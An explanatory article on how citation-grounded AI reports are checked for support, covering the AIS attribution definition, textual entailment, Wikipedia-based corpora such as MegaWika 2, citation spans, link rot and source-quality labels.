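# Citation-grounded report generation: how source-linked corpora are used to check whether claims are supported

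## What does it mean for a source to support a claim?

In citation-grounded report generation, a language model writes a long text on some question and cites documents as sources for its sentences. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a passage a fragment of a word at a time. Its writing is fluent whether or not it is accurate, so a reader cannot tell from the prose alone which sentences to trust. Citations let the reader check a sentence against its source. Companies now sell "deep research" agents, which *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) describes as investigating the web in many steps and producing cited reports. Few readers will open every source in such a report, so researchers build programs to check the sentences. To build and test these programs, they need large collections of sentences paired with their sources. All of this work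 depends on the relation of support between a source and a sentence.

### How a model writes from documents

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name for a system with two kinds of memory. One is parametric memory, meaning whatever the model retained in its numerical weights during training. The other is a searchable store of text, in their case Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A program called a retriever turned every passage into a list of numbers (a vector), did the same with the incoming question, and picked out the few passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A second program, the generator, then received the question together with a retrieved passage and wrote an answer. In one of the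 two versions they built, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*. The first factor measures how well a passage fits the question, and the second how likely the generator is to write *y* with that passage in front of it. Every retrieved passage contributes to the sum. What comes out is an answer, with no mark on it of the passage it came from.

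Most current systems paste the retrieved passages into the model's prompt, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as the default. The paper distinguishes pipelines, where the designer fixes in advance when searches happen, from agents, where the model controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop as it works. Neither produces citations by itself. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a review of 134 papers on evidence-based text generation, points out that standard RAG needs an added mechanism for referring back to the retrieved documents. Some systems instead write the answer first and then look for a document to attach to each claim, an approach taken by 18% of the reviewed work that draws on outside evidence.

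*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) defines a report as a text meant to meet an explicitly stated information need. Its writer finds relevant documents in a collection, puts their relevant information into words, and cites them. The request for a report is much more detailed than a search query and can describe who is asking and why, what the report must contain, what the reader already knows, and limits such as length. A citation links a piece of the report, typically a sentence, to a piece of the collection, typically a whole document. Mayfield and colleagues focus on reports that inform an analyst, and say that their framework suits reports with novel analysis less well. This restriction makes checking tractable, because if all the substance of a report comes from the collection, someone can compare each substantive sentence with the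 collection.

### "According to the source"

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) formalized this kind of checking as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s*, understood as of a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", whose truth depends on when they are said. The system must also supply *P* with the statement, so support from a document it hasn't identified doesn't count.

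Many sentences have to be spelled out before they can go into this test. "He was 25 years old" has no definite meaning alone, but in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The test applies to this spelled-out version, which linguists call an explicature. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports it, because readers can work out his age from the two dates. A sentence with no clear meaning even in context fails before anyone checks the source.

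For this reason Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge first whether the sentence was understandable without the source, and then whether the source supported all of it. Five people judged each item. Their agreement on the second question was decent but well short of unanimous, ranging from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Some of the disagreement was about how much a reader may infer. One passage named the founder of a charity fund only as "mayer", though its next sentence mentioned "john mayer items". The annotators accepted it as support for a sentence about John Mayer, but two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, did not. The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" allows either policy, so two evaluations can both use the definition and still differ in strictness.

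Sentences written by people often fail the test too. In one dataset, people replied in conversations with a sentence from Wikipedia at hand, and only 16% of their replies were attributable to that sentence. For summaries made from journalists' highlights of their own news stories, the figure was 54%. Nobody had told these writers to stay within the text, and they added opinions or things they assumed their readers knew. Anyone using human-written sentences to learn about support should expect some of them to go beyond their sources.

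### Four questions about one sentence

In an invented example, a report contains the sentence "The footbridge at Lower Marling opened in 1931" and cites the Lower Marling parish newsletter, which has the line "Our footbridge, opened in 1931, needs new planks." The newsletter supports the sentence, and a reader can see that from the two texts alone. Whether the sentence is true depends on when the bridge opened, whether the source is reliable depends on how accurate the newsletter generally is, and whether the writer relied on the newsletter depends on how the writer came to write the sentence. The answer to all four questions is usually yes, which is probably why people treat them as one question. Each row below changes one circumstance and, as a result, one answer.

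| What changes | Does the source support it? | Is it true? | Is the source reliable? | Did the writer rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful editor made a rare misprint, and the bridge in fact opened in 1913 | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| The newsletter dates the opening only to "the year after the flood"; the model guessed 1930 for the flood, and guessed right | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
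| The newsletter gets most of its dates wrong, though not this one | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| The model wrote the sentence from memory, and a search attached the newsletter afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The AIS definition deliberately covers only support. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures and avoid absolute judgments of whether a statement is factual. Mayfield and colleagues go further and assume, for evaluation, that the documents are truthful. A report therefore loses no credit for accurately repeating a misprint in a source.

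The lucky guess about the flood does badly under the same rules, even though it is true. Mayfield and colleagues count "true information that is unattested" as hallucination, alongside falsehood, and with good reason. A reader who has only the newsletter cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so accepting the citation for one would mean accepting it for the other.

Reliance is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because two reports could be identical, citations included, and differ only in where their sentences came from. A source can support a sentence even if the model never used it. As a sanity check, Rashkin and colleagues included models that never saw the source document, and between 22% and 25% of their understandable answers were still attributable to it, compared with about 88% when models saw the document. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8%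 of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Researchers use the term faithful attribution for a citation to the source that the model actually used. Mayfield and colleagues seem to want this when they require each sentence to cite the documents "from which it was derived". But they check whether reading the document would verify the sentence, and a source found after the sentence was written can pass that check.

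### Entailment and partial support

Programs that check citations mostly treat support as textual entailment, a relation between a text *T* and a hypothesis *H*. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini made recognizing entailment a shared task for competing systems in the PASCAL research network's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* defines *T* as entailing *H* when people who read *T* would ordinarily conclude that *H* is very probably true. The relation runs in one direction. For example, "John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book", but not the reverse.

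Defining support requires human readers because logical implication accepts too much and also misses real cases of support, as Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Textual Entailment*. Every text logically implies that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas. "There are Algerians in Paris" supports "There are Algerians in France", but does not logically imply it without a fact about geography that the sentence does not contain. Similarly, "Most of the passengers survived" leads any competent reader to conclude that some died, though the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived.

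Defining entailment by what readers infer handles these cases but creates new ones. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer "I am reading something right now", so Korman and colleagues require that the inference come from the text itself. A reader can also infer from "All your base are belong to us" that its author is not a native speaker of English, so they require that the inference come from what the text asserts, not from its grammar. In their final version, *T* entails *H* when a person reading *T* would typically "be justified in inferring" what *H* asserts from what *T* asserts. The requirement that the inference be justified matters most for checking citations, because many readers will infer "coffee prolongs life" from "people who drink coffee live longer", even though the first claim is not supported by the second.

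A source often supports only part of a sentence. The original PASCAL guidelines count the hypothesis as false if any part of it cannot be inferred from the text, but they allow inferences that are very probable without being certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 "that killed" a cardinal, and the annotators accepted that the cardinal died in 1993, although he could have survived into the next year. AIS also requires support for every part. One answer in the AIS study called "You'll Never Walk Alone" a show tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The passage supplied with it, which was about Liverpool football club, traced the song to *Carousel* but gave no year, so the whole sentence failed. This rule is sensible for a short sentence but severe for one with six facts, since a single missing date gives it the same score as pure invention. Evaluators can soften the rule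 by adding a grade for partial support, or by splitting the sentence into smaller claims and judging each one.

Sources can also support a claim jointly. If one page gave only Harrison's birth date and another only the album's release date, the statement about his age would need both pages to support it. A checker that looks at cited pages one at a time would wrongly reject it.

### Precision and recall

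These checks are usually scored by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items a system picked out that were correct, and recall is the share of the items it should have picked out that it found. Suppose a report has 100 sentences, 20 of which are not supported by their sources. A checking program flags 10 sentences, and 8 of those are unsupported. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.8, so most of its flags are correct, but its recall is 8/20, or 0.4, so it misses more than half of the unsupported sentences. A program that flagged all 100 sentences would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.2, so neither score is very informative alone. Mayfield and colleagues apply the same measures to the report itself, calculating precision over its sentences and recall over the pieces of information it should contain.

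### Why the address of a source is not enough

Each of these tests compares the text of a source with the text of a claim. An entailment model, for example, needs both texts, so a web address alone is not enough. Fetching the page later may fail, because pages move, disappear or sit behind paywalls. *MegaWika 2* (Barham, May and Van Durme, 2025) gathers 172 million web citations from Wikipedia, but only 63 million of them include text from the cited page.

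A short extract can also mislead. Korman and colleagues show that entailment is nonmonotonic, which means that adding to a text can cancel something it entailed before. "The footbridge opened in 1931" supports the sentence about Lower Marling, but not if the next line of the newsletter is "That, at least, is the date on the plaque; the council minutes show 1932." So a checker needs enough of the source to catch such a line. The checker also needs the same copy that other researchers have so that their results are comparable, which is partly why Mayfield and colleagues confine report writers to a fixed collection of documents. A source-linked corpus meets both needs by storing a sentence that someone wrote, the citation attached to it, and the text of the cited page as it was when the corpus builders fetched it.

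## What does a source-linked corpus contain?

The corpora described here all come from Wikipedia, because its volunteer editors have already written the sentences and cited sources for many of them. Wikipedia's "Citing sources" page requires inline citations (markers in the text that point to a reference) for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, so many uncontroversial sentences have none. Whoever builds a corpus from this text must decide whether to attach each source to the whole article, a passage of a few sentences, or an exact place within one sentence, and the choice limits what anyone can later check.

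### Sources attached to whole articles

In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) built WikiSum to train a model to write Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a summary of its sources. Each example contains an article's title, a set of source documents, and the article text that the model should learn to produce from them. The documents include every cited page they could download. Because the median article had only two citations, they added up to ten Google results for each section title, excluding the article itself and close copies of it. They kept about 2.3 million articles, each with at least one downloadable citation.

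The sentences in such an example aren't linked to individual documents, and most of the documents were never cited by an editor. Only 59.2% of the words in the articles' opening sections appear in the documents, compared with 76% to 79% for two datasets of news summaries. Some of the missing words presumably come from paraphrasing and others from facts that none of the documents contain, but the percentage doesn't show how many come from each.

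WebBrain is larger, with 14.86 million English Wikipedia pages and 259.5 million references. To make training examples from it, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *WebBrain*, used the first section of each article as the text to generate, and cut each cited page down to the one passage that shared the most words with the sentence citing it. Their score is

|((Q ∪ T) ∩ V) − S| / |T − S|

where *T* is the set of words in the sentence, *V* the words in the source passage, *Q* the words in the article's title, and *S* a list of very common words that don't count. The invented sentence "The footbridge at Lower Marling opened in 1931" has five words that count. A newsletter with the line "Our footbridge, opened in 1931, needs new planks" contains three of them, so it scores 3/5, or 0.6. A newsletter with the line "The footbridge had not opened by 1931" would also score 0.6.

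Qian and colleagues also used this score to discard references that fell below a threshold, since the citation might be wrong, and to add citations to uncited sentences when a passage matched well enough. These changes make sense for training a model to write like Wikipedia, but they make the data much less useful for testing whether a program can recognize support, because some citations were assigned by a word-matching formula and the worst-matching human citations were removed.

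### Passages paired with sources

Barham, Weller and colleagues (2023) built *MegaWika* from the links that Wikipedia editors had made between passages and their sources. They searched Wikipedia in 50 languages for passages of one to three sentences ending in a citation to a web page, then downloaded each page, removed menus and advertisements, and stored the remaining text beside the passage. Each passage also has an English translation where needed, an automatic analysis of the events it describes, and machine-generated questions with answers. They report 13 million articles and 71 million passage-source pairs.

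Some pairs don't include the source's text. When Barham and colleagues downloaded the published corpus while working on its successor, they found 63 million pairs, 30 million of which included text. The *Dataset Card for MegaWika for Report Generation*, from HLTCOE, the Johns Hopkins language technology center that built the corpus, also lists 30 million passages.

MegaWika's pairs have two drawbacks for checking support. Each entry holds only one source, so the corpus can't represent a sentence that needs two pages together to support it, like the example of George Harrison's age. The corpus includes each article's full text, but the entries don't record where in the article a passage appears, so a user has to find it again.

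### From a Wikipedia dump to MegaWika 2

MegaWika 2 stores whole articles and keeps each citation where it appears in the sentence. It is built from dumps, which are files containing the current pages of one language edition of Wikipedia. The first release uses the dumps of 1 May 2024 for the same 50 languages. Wikimedia regularly deletes old dumps, so the builders had to download each one within a couple of months of its creation.

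The next step is to parse the articles, which editors write in Wikitext, a markup language with special codes for headings, tables, footnotes and so on. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, most builders of training corpora flatten this markup into plain text and lose the structure. Barham and colleagues instead convert every page into a list of elements such as headings, paragraphs, tables and infoboxes (the fact boxes beside many articles), and then split the paragraphs into sentences. This is difficult because each language edition has its own conventions. The English edition marks image pages with the prefix "File:", but other editions use different prefixes, often several for the same thing, so Barham and colleagues had to compile lists of them for every language.

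The program also finds citations during parsing. Editors can write a citation between a pair of "ref" tags or with a template, a reusable piece of markup with blanks for details such as title and date. They can also name a citation once and reuse it by name, and the program then looks up the original. The program recognizes several families of templates but misses others, including `harv` and `sfn`, which produce short author-and-year notes, and some used mainly outside English. A sentence whose only citation uses one of the missed templates looks uncited in the corpus. An empty citation list may mean that the editors thought the sentence needed no citation, that a citation later in the paragraph covers it, or that the program missed one.

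The program then tries to download the page for every citation with a web address. It stops each download after ten seconds and skips any page whose code is longer than a million characters. A tool called Trafilatura extracts the main text, and the program discards texts with fewer than 100 words, which usually come from error pages and paywalls.

The program counts words by looking for the white space between them, which fails for Chinese because it is written without spaces between words. The program would count a 2,000-character Chinese news report with 30 spaces and line breaks as about 31 words and discard it, just as it would a short error message. The problem depends on the language of the cited page, so an English page cited in a Chinese article isn't affected. Barham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to revisit the filter.

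The program also doesn't extract text from PDF files. In a preliminary analysis, about 95% of the sources by size were ordinary web pages, so the loss looks small overall. The loss is probably uneven, because official reports and scientific papers are often PDFs, and an article on drainage policy will depend on them more than one on a pop singer.

Three more stages follow extraction. First, the translation model NLLB-200 translates every non-English heading and sentence into English. Translating the billion sentences and headings took 16 high-end graphics processors just over two weeks. A second model then grades each downloaded text from 1 to 5 for how usable it is. The last stage, enrichment, adds each article's creation date, links to articles on the same topic in other languages, and any quotation from the source that an editor included in the citation. The program finds these quotations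 by looking for a template field named "quote", so it can miss them in editions that use a different name for the field.

### What a record looks like

Each article in the finished corpus is a nested record of elements. A paragraph element contains sentences, and each sentence contains its citations. The invented paragraph below uses a shortened version of this format, with descriptions in place of the web addresses.

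```json
{
  "type": "paragraph",
  "sentences": [
    {
      "text": "The village spans the Marl.",
      "citations": [],
      "citations_needed": []
    },
    {
      "text": "The footbridge at Lower Marling opened in 1931 and closed in 1978.",
      "citations": [
        {
          "char_index": 46,
          "url": "(address of the parish newsletter)",
          "source_text": "... Our footbridge, opened in 1931, needs new planks. ...",
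          "source_snippet": null,
          "source_quality_label": 5
        },
        {
          "char_index": 66,
          "url": "(address of the council minutes)",
          "source_text": null,
          "source_download_error": "ConnectTimeoutError",
          "source_snippet": "The council closed the footbridge on 3 May 1978.",
          "source_quality_label": null
        }
      ],
      "citations_needed": []
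    }
  ]
}
```

The field `char_index` gives each citation's character offset. The first citation comes after 46 characters, right after "1931", and the second after 66, right after the full stop. The record includes the newsletter's text, but the council's server did not respond, so the second citation has an error message and the editor's quotation instead of source text. That quotation is enough to check the closing date, but a checker that reads only `source_text` would have nothing to check the date against.

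The `citations_needed` list holds the "citation needed" tags that editors add to claims that ought to have a source, along with each tag's offset. These tags are useful because, unlike an empty citation list, they record a person's judgment that a particular claim lacks a source.

Each article also has a list of excerpts. An excerpt is three consecutive sentences from one paragraph, or fewer near the paragraph's start, and its last sentence has at least one citation. Only that sentence's citations are included with the excerpt. Excerpts can overlap, so counting their sentences can count some twice. Offsets are measured from the start of the enclosing sentence or excerpt. In the example, the excerpt begins with the sentence about the Marl, which takes up 27 characters and a space, so the two citations have offsets of 74 and 94 in the excerpt, 28 more than in their own sentence.

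### What an offset leaves open

The offset records the marker's position in the text. In the example, this shows that the newsletter is cited for the opening date and probably not for the closing date, a distinction that would be lost if the corpus attached both sources to the whole sentence. But the offset doesn't show how much text a citation covers. The marker at 66 could apply to "closed in 1978" alone, to the whole sentence, or even to the sentence about the Marl as well. If the council minutes mention only the closure, they fully support the cited text only on the first reading.

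Wikipedia's rules don't resolve this. According to Wikipedia's "Directly supports" page, a citation's position, or even its existence, is "unrelated to whether a source directly supports the material." The rule concerns what the source contains, and editors differ in where they place citations.

In *Fine-Grained Citation Span Detection for References in Wikipedia*, Fetahu, Markert and Anand (2017) studied how much text citations usually cover. They took 509 citations to news or web pages, each with its surrounding paragraph, and split the paragraphs into fragments at commas and other punctuation. They read each cited page and marked by hand which fragments it covered. One annotator labeled everything, and a second relabeled a tenth of the cases, with high agreement (0.84 out of 1).

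About 63% of the citations covered more than half a sentence and up to a full one. About 10% covered half a sentence or less. For example, one sentence about Barack Obama has a citation marker after his date of birth, another after the hospital and city, and a third after the statement that no earlier president was born in Hawaii. The remaining 28% covered more than one sentence, and some of these skipped a sentence in between. In 3.7% of cases, the covered text included something after the marker.

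The obvious rule is to assume that a citation covers exactly the sentence it appears in. Fetahu and colleagues estimate that this picks the right span about 64% of the time. When the true span was half a sentence or less, the rule added extra words equal to 182% of the span's length on average. When the span was longer than two sentences, the rule captured only about a third of it. They trained a classifier that beat the rule on the shortest spans but scored lower over all cases (0.75 against 0.82 on a measure that combines precision and recall). The classifier used hand-designed features and predates current language models, so its scores are weak evidence of what is possible now.

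These labels also can't show that a citation fails to support its text, because Fetahu and colleagues defined a citation's span as the text its source covers and left out citations that did not suit their paragraph at all. Any text the source doesn't support simply falls outside the span. A checker needs the span the editor meant the citation to support, which the editor didn't write down. Someone testing support on MegaWika 2 therefore has to choose a rule, such as "the text between the previous marker and this one" or "the whole sentence, with all its sources together", and report it. In the footbridge example, the first rule compares the council minutes with "and closed in 1978", and the second compares both sources with both dates.

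### How many citations come with text

The table gives the counts that Barham and colleagues report for the corpus as a whole and for its English part.

| | All 50 languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| "Articles" | 77 million | 10 million |
| Sentences | 1 billion | 228 million |
| Citations | 237 million | 74 million |
| Citations to web pages | 172 million | 57 million |
| Web citations with extracted text | 63 million | 22 million |

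Of the 237 million citations, 65 million have no web address. These are mostly citations of books and other printed works, and the corpus stores the reference but no text from the work. Of the 172 million citations that do have an address, 37% have text, so a program can check about 27% of all citations. On the dataset's public page, Barham and colleagues report 71 million scraped citations from the same dumps. The two figures may reflect different stages of filtering, so researchers who use the corpus should count the citations in their own copy.

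Many of the 63 million citations with text share a source. The 172 million web citations point to only 87 million distinct addresses, and about a quarter of those yielded text, so the texts come from roughly 22 million pages, each cited nearly three times on average. If the corpus is used both to train and to test a checker, splitting it by page keeps the same source from appearing in both sets.

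The 77 million articles include many pages that are not encyclopedia entries. The builders removed redirects (pages that only forward the reader to another title), one type of stub, and pages with "Category:" in the title. Among titles that were new since the first MegaWika, Barham and colleagues still found file pages, templates, categories, very short entries, and pages that consist mostly of lists, such as discographies and competition results. Some category pages in other languages probably remained because the filter looks for the English word.

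Most of these pages have few citations or none, which distorts averages. MegaWika 2 has fewer sources with text per article than the first MegaWika in all but two languages, but much of this apparent decline comes from its many thin pages. Among articles that appear in both corpora, the newer one has more web citations per article in all but four languages. When the builders need ordinary articles, they exclude the thin pages by dropping titles with a colon or a slash. This rough filter would also remove *2001: A Space Odyssey* and AC/DC.

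The gap between MegaWika 2 and WebBrain is harder to explain. WebBrain has about 260 million references from 15 million English pages, while MegaWika 2 has 57 million web citations from 10 million. Including pages with few citations can't explain the gap, because it would lower the average per page but not the total. Barham and colleagues requested the full WebBrain dataset in early 2025 but received no reply, so they used the 500-article sample that Qian and colleagues had released. They found 494 of those articles on Wikipedia, and for these MegaWika 2 had 22 citations per article to WebBrain's 19. MegaWika 2's parser therefore doesn't seem to be missing most of the citations on the pages it reads. Barham and colleagues call the overall drop "concerning" but don't identify its cause.

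### Why so many pages are missing

Some cited pages had text in the first MegaWika but none in the second, about two years later. To find out why, Barham and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 30 of these pages again. They left out links to the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, because it limits how fast programs can download from it, which causes many predictable failures.

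| Result of the new attempt | Pages |
|---|---|
| Text extracted successfully | 2 |
| Server could not be reached after repeated attempts | 6 |
| Server stopped responding | 1 |
| "Forbidden" (error 403) | 7 |
| "Not found" (error 404) | 9 |
| Page arrived as an empty frame without content | 3 |
| Page had too few words | 2 |

Better software would have recovered at most four of the 30. Two of those worked the second time, and the other two, a product listing and an advertisement for an app, had too few words. Barham and colleagues take the rest as a sign that Wikipedia's sources are gradually becoming inaccessible (link rot).

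That is a fair conclusion about the direction, but the study doesn't show how fast it happens. All 30 pages were already known losses, so the sample can't show how many pages survived. Not all the losses are dead links. Nine pages (30%) were plainly gone, but the sample is so small that the true share among such losses could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The seven "forbidden" pages may well open in an ordinary browser, because many sites block automated programs but admit people. A reader may therefore still be able to consult these sources even though a checking program can't.

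Since 2015, Wikipedia bots have countered link rot by saving copies of cited pages in web archives and replacing broken links with links to those copies. The bots act when someone edits a page, so they can miss sources on pages that nobody has edited. Download limits also make it hard for a scraper working through millions of links to retrieve the archived copies.

Even a successful download captures the page only as it stood that day, which may be ten years after an editor cited it. If the site has rewritten the page in the meantime, the stored text may no longer contain the line the editor relied on, and a checker would wrongly mark the claim as unsupported. A later version may also add a fact that the cited version lacked, making an unsupported claim look supported. The record includes the download date but, apart from the occasional quotation, no copy of what the editor saw.

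### Fetching the sources again

The public release of MegaWika 2 leaves out the scraped text of the cited pages. Barham and colleagues provide the articles, the citations and their URLs, and a program, `rehydrate-citations.py`, that downloads the cited pages again. The figure of 63 million texts therefore applies to the builders' own copy, and a new user gets only the pages that can still be downloaded. Two groups that run the program a year apart will end up with different corpora. Two groups that run it on the same day may too, if more websites block one group's connection than the other's.

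A failed download is easy to notice because it leaves an error message in the record, but a changed page is harder to spot. The release also contains quality grades, which the grading model assigned to the builders' copy of each page. If the parish newsletter's site has since added a paywall, a user could download a request for payment labelled with the original page's grade of 5.

Two checkers "tested on MegaWika 2" may therefore have read different sources, and a gap of a few points between their scores could come from differences between the downloads. Running both on one stored copy removes this problem. A group that can't share its copy can still publish a list of the citations it fetched, with the fetch dates and a hash of each text (a short code that changes if the text does), so that others can check which of their own texts match.

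## What do source-quality labels measure?

MegaWika 2's `source_quality_label` gives a grade from 1 to 5 to the text the scraper retrieved, not to the publication it came from, so the name is misleading. The grade is useful because a download can succeed and still return the wrong text. Many sites send a "page not found" notice with the code that normally means success, and the notice passes the 100-word minimum if enough menus and links surround it. Barham and colleagues graded these texts instead of deleting them, so that users could choose their own cut-off.

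### Five grades for scraped text

The table paraphrases the five descriptions. In the invented examples, a Wikipedia editor has cited a newsletter article about a footbridge.

| Grade | What the scraped text is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not the source: an error message, paywall notice, menu or advertising | "Subscribe to continue reading", then a list of offers |
| 2 | Probably not the source, or not readable | The opening lines of ten unrelated articles |
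| 3 | Possibly the source | The newsletter's "About us" page |
| 4 | The source, with distracting faults | The article, with one paragraph repeated three times |
| 5 | The source, clean or nearly so | The whole article, with two stray links |

Each grade reflects both whether the text is the page the editor meant to cite and how easy it is to read. Grade 2 therefore includes a legible list of irrelevant headlines as well as the right table with scrambled columns. The scrambled table may still contain the number needed to support a Wikipedia sentence.

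### From 200 human grades to 63 million predictions

Two of the paper's authors first graded 100 texts on a 100-point slider, knowing only which end was good. The texts came from all the corpus's languages, and each was cut to 5,000 characters and shown with an English machine translation. The two then discussed the 25 texts on which they differed most, wrote the five descriptions, graded the 100 texts again and added 100 more. Barham and colleagues give no figure for how well the two agreed once they had the descriptions, so it is hard to say how well a program should be expected to do. The 200 texts average about four for each of the 50 languages.

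Barham and colleagues then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o do the same job. They prompted it to act as an analyst hoping to use the source in an article, and gave it the beginning of the text, the web address and the five grade descriptions. In the version they chose, GPT-4o's grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the human ones, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the grades, were lower, at 0.68 (Spearman) and 0.63 (Kendall). With three grades instead of five, they rose to 0.81 and 0.78. This suggests that GPT-4o and the annotators mostly agreed about which texts were junk and disagreed more about neighboring grades, such as 4 and 5. The team kept five grades anyway, because prospective users wanted a finer choice of cut-offs.

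GPT-4o then graded 50,000 texts, 1,000 per language, based on only their first 2,000 characters. To grade the whole corpus, Barham and colleagues trained a much smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 60% of these labels and held back 20% for the final test. The model produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, and fixed thresholds turn the score into a grade. Each result below is an average over the languages that had at least five test texts with that grade. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

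| Grade | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The 0.97 in the last row measures how well the small model imitates GPT-4o, not how accurate it is, because the "correct" answers in this test are GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o regularly misjudges some kind of page, the small model learns the same mistake and the test counts it as correct. The only comparison with people is the correlation on 200 texts, and that is for GPT-4o, not for the model that graded the corpus. F1 also favors common classes. If 80% of the test texts had a grade of 4 or 5, a program that gave every text one of those grades would score 0.89. The model does better than that, and its result for grade 1 shows that it can recognize junk.

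The middle grades are much less reliable. When the model assigns a 2, GPT-4o agrees less than half the time, and eight languages, including Persian and Vietnamese, had too few grade-2 texts to test. For grade 3, 36 of the 50 languages, including English, had too few texts, so the 0.62 comes from only 14 languages. The safest choice for a user who wants clean text is therefore to keep both grades 4 and 5. Keeping only grade 5 would lose about a fifth of the texts that GPT-4o graded 5.

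### Clean pages that make bad evidence

Neither model saw the Wikipedia sentence that cites the page, so the grade can't measure whether the page supports that sentence. GPT-4o had the web address as a clue to what the editor meant to cite, but the small model had only the text. None of the five descriptions concerns reliability.

For example, the invented sentence "The footbridge at Lower Marling closed in 1978" cites a page called "Bridges of the Marl" on the council's website. The scraper retrieves the whole page, which describes the ironwork, the builder and the opening in 1931 but doesn't mention any closure. The text deserves a source-quality label of 5 even though it doesn't support the sentence.

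Another invented sentence, "Water from the Marl cures gout", cites an article on the website of a company that bottles the water. The article states this in clear prose. Its text also deserves a 5 and supports the sentence, but the company is a poor authority on gout. By contrast, a paywall notice from a careful newspaper gets a 1, although the article behind it may be correct and support the sentence.

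### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

Judging the bottling company requires a label for the publisher. English Wikipedia's editors keep such labels in a list of "perennial sources", publications whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They hold these debates on a public noticeboard and record the outcome as generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. Editors list a source because its reliability has been disputed, so an excellent journal that nobody has questioned may be absent. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) counted 356 web domains on the list in September 2021.

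Some entries are narrower than a whole website. As of June 2024, editors considered Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science, but not on other subjects. They rate the technology site CNET separately for three periods, and the worst rating starts in November 2022, when CNET began publishing articles written by AI. A dataset with one label per website loses these distinctions.

Researchers also disagree about which sources to count as unreliable. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) trained a program to predict reliability, using 184 generally reliable domains as good examples. The bad examples were 178 generally unreliable, 125 deprecated and 569 blacklisted domains, and the paper left out the 137 without consensus. About 65% of the bad examples are therefore blacklisted sites, usually blacklisted because people kept inserting links to them, so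 a program trained on these labels may partly learn to recognize spam. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) counts only deprecated and blacklisted domains as "non-authoritative", so a generally unreliable newspaper is a bad source in the 2024 dataset but not in this one.

Far fewer source-quality labels exist outside English. The comparative study found lists in 12 language editions in May 2023, only six of which were actively maintained. The Persian list had 14 web sources, and the French one had no explicit reliability labels. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* therefore applies the English list to other editions. This supplies labels where none exist, but they reflect the judgments of English Wikipedia's editors, who have probably never discussed most of the publications that a Nepali article cites.

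The list is controversial. The *Daily Mail* contested the editors' 2017 decision to ban it in most cases. More than 40 Jewish organizations criticized a 2024 decision that the Anti-Defamation League was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and American conservatives accuse the editors of bias against conservative outlets. Defenders answer that the debates are public and anyone can read the reasons. That is a real advantage over a private blacklist, but it doesn't show that the editors judge similar errors equally harshly on both sides of politics. Testing that would require checking the facts in a sample of articles from each outlet.

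### Ratings of news sites

NewsGuard, one of several organizations that rate news sites professionally, employs journalists to score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), a site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for regularly correcting errors and 7.5 for disclosing who owns and finances it. NewsGuard considers a site generally not credible if it scores below 60, but a site that repeatedly published false content and met every other criterion would score 78. So the score measures good journalistic practice as a whole, including but not limited to accuracy.

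Other raters read samples of an outlet's coverage. Media Bias/Fact Check reviews at least ten headlines and five stories per outlet, according to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022). At Ad Fontes Media, at least three analysts with a mix of left, right and center views score each article for bias and reliability, according to *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023).

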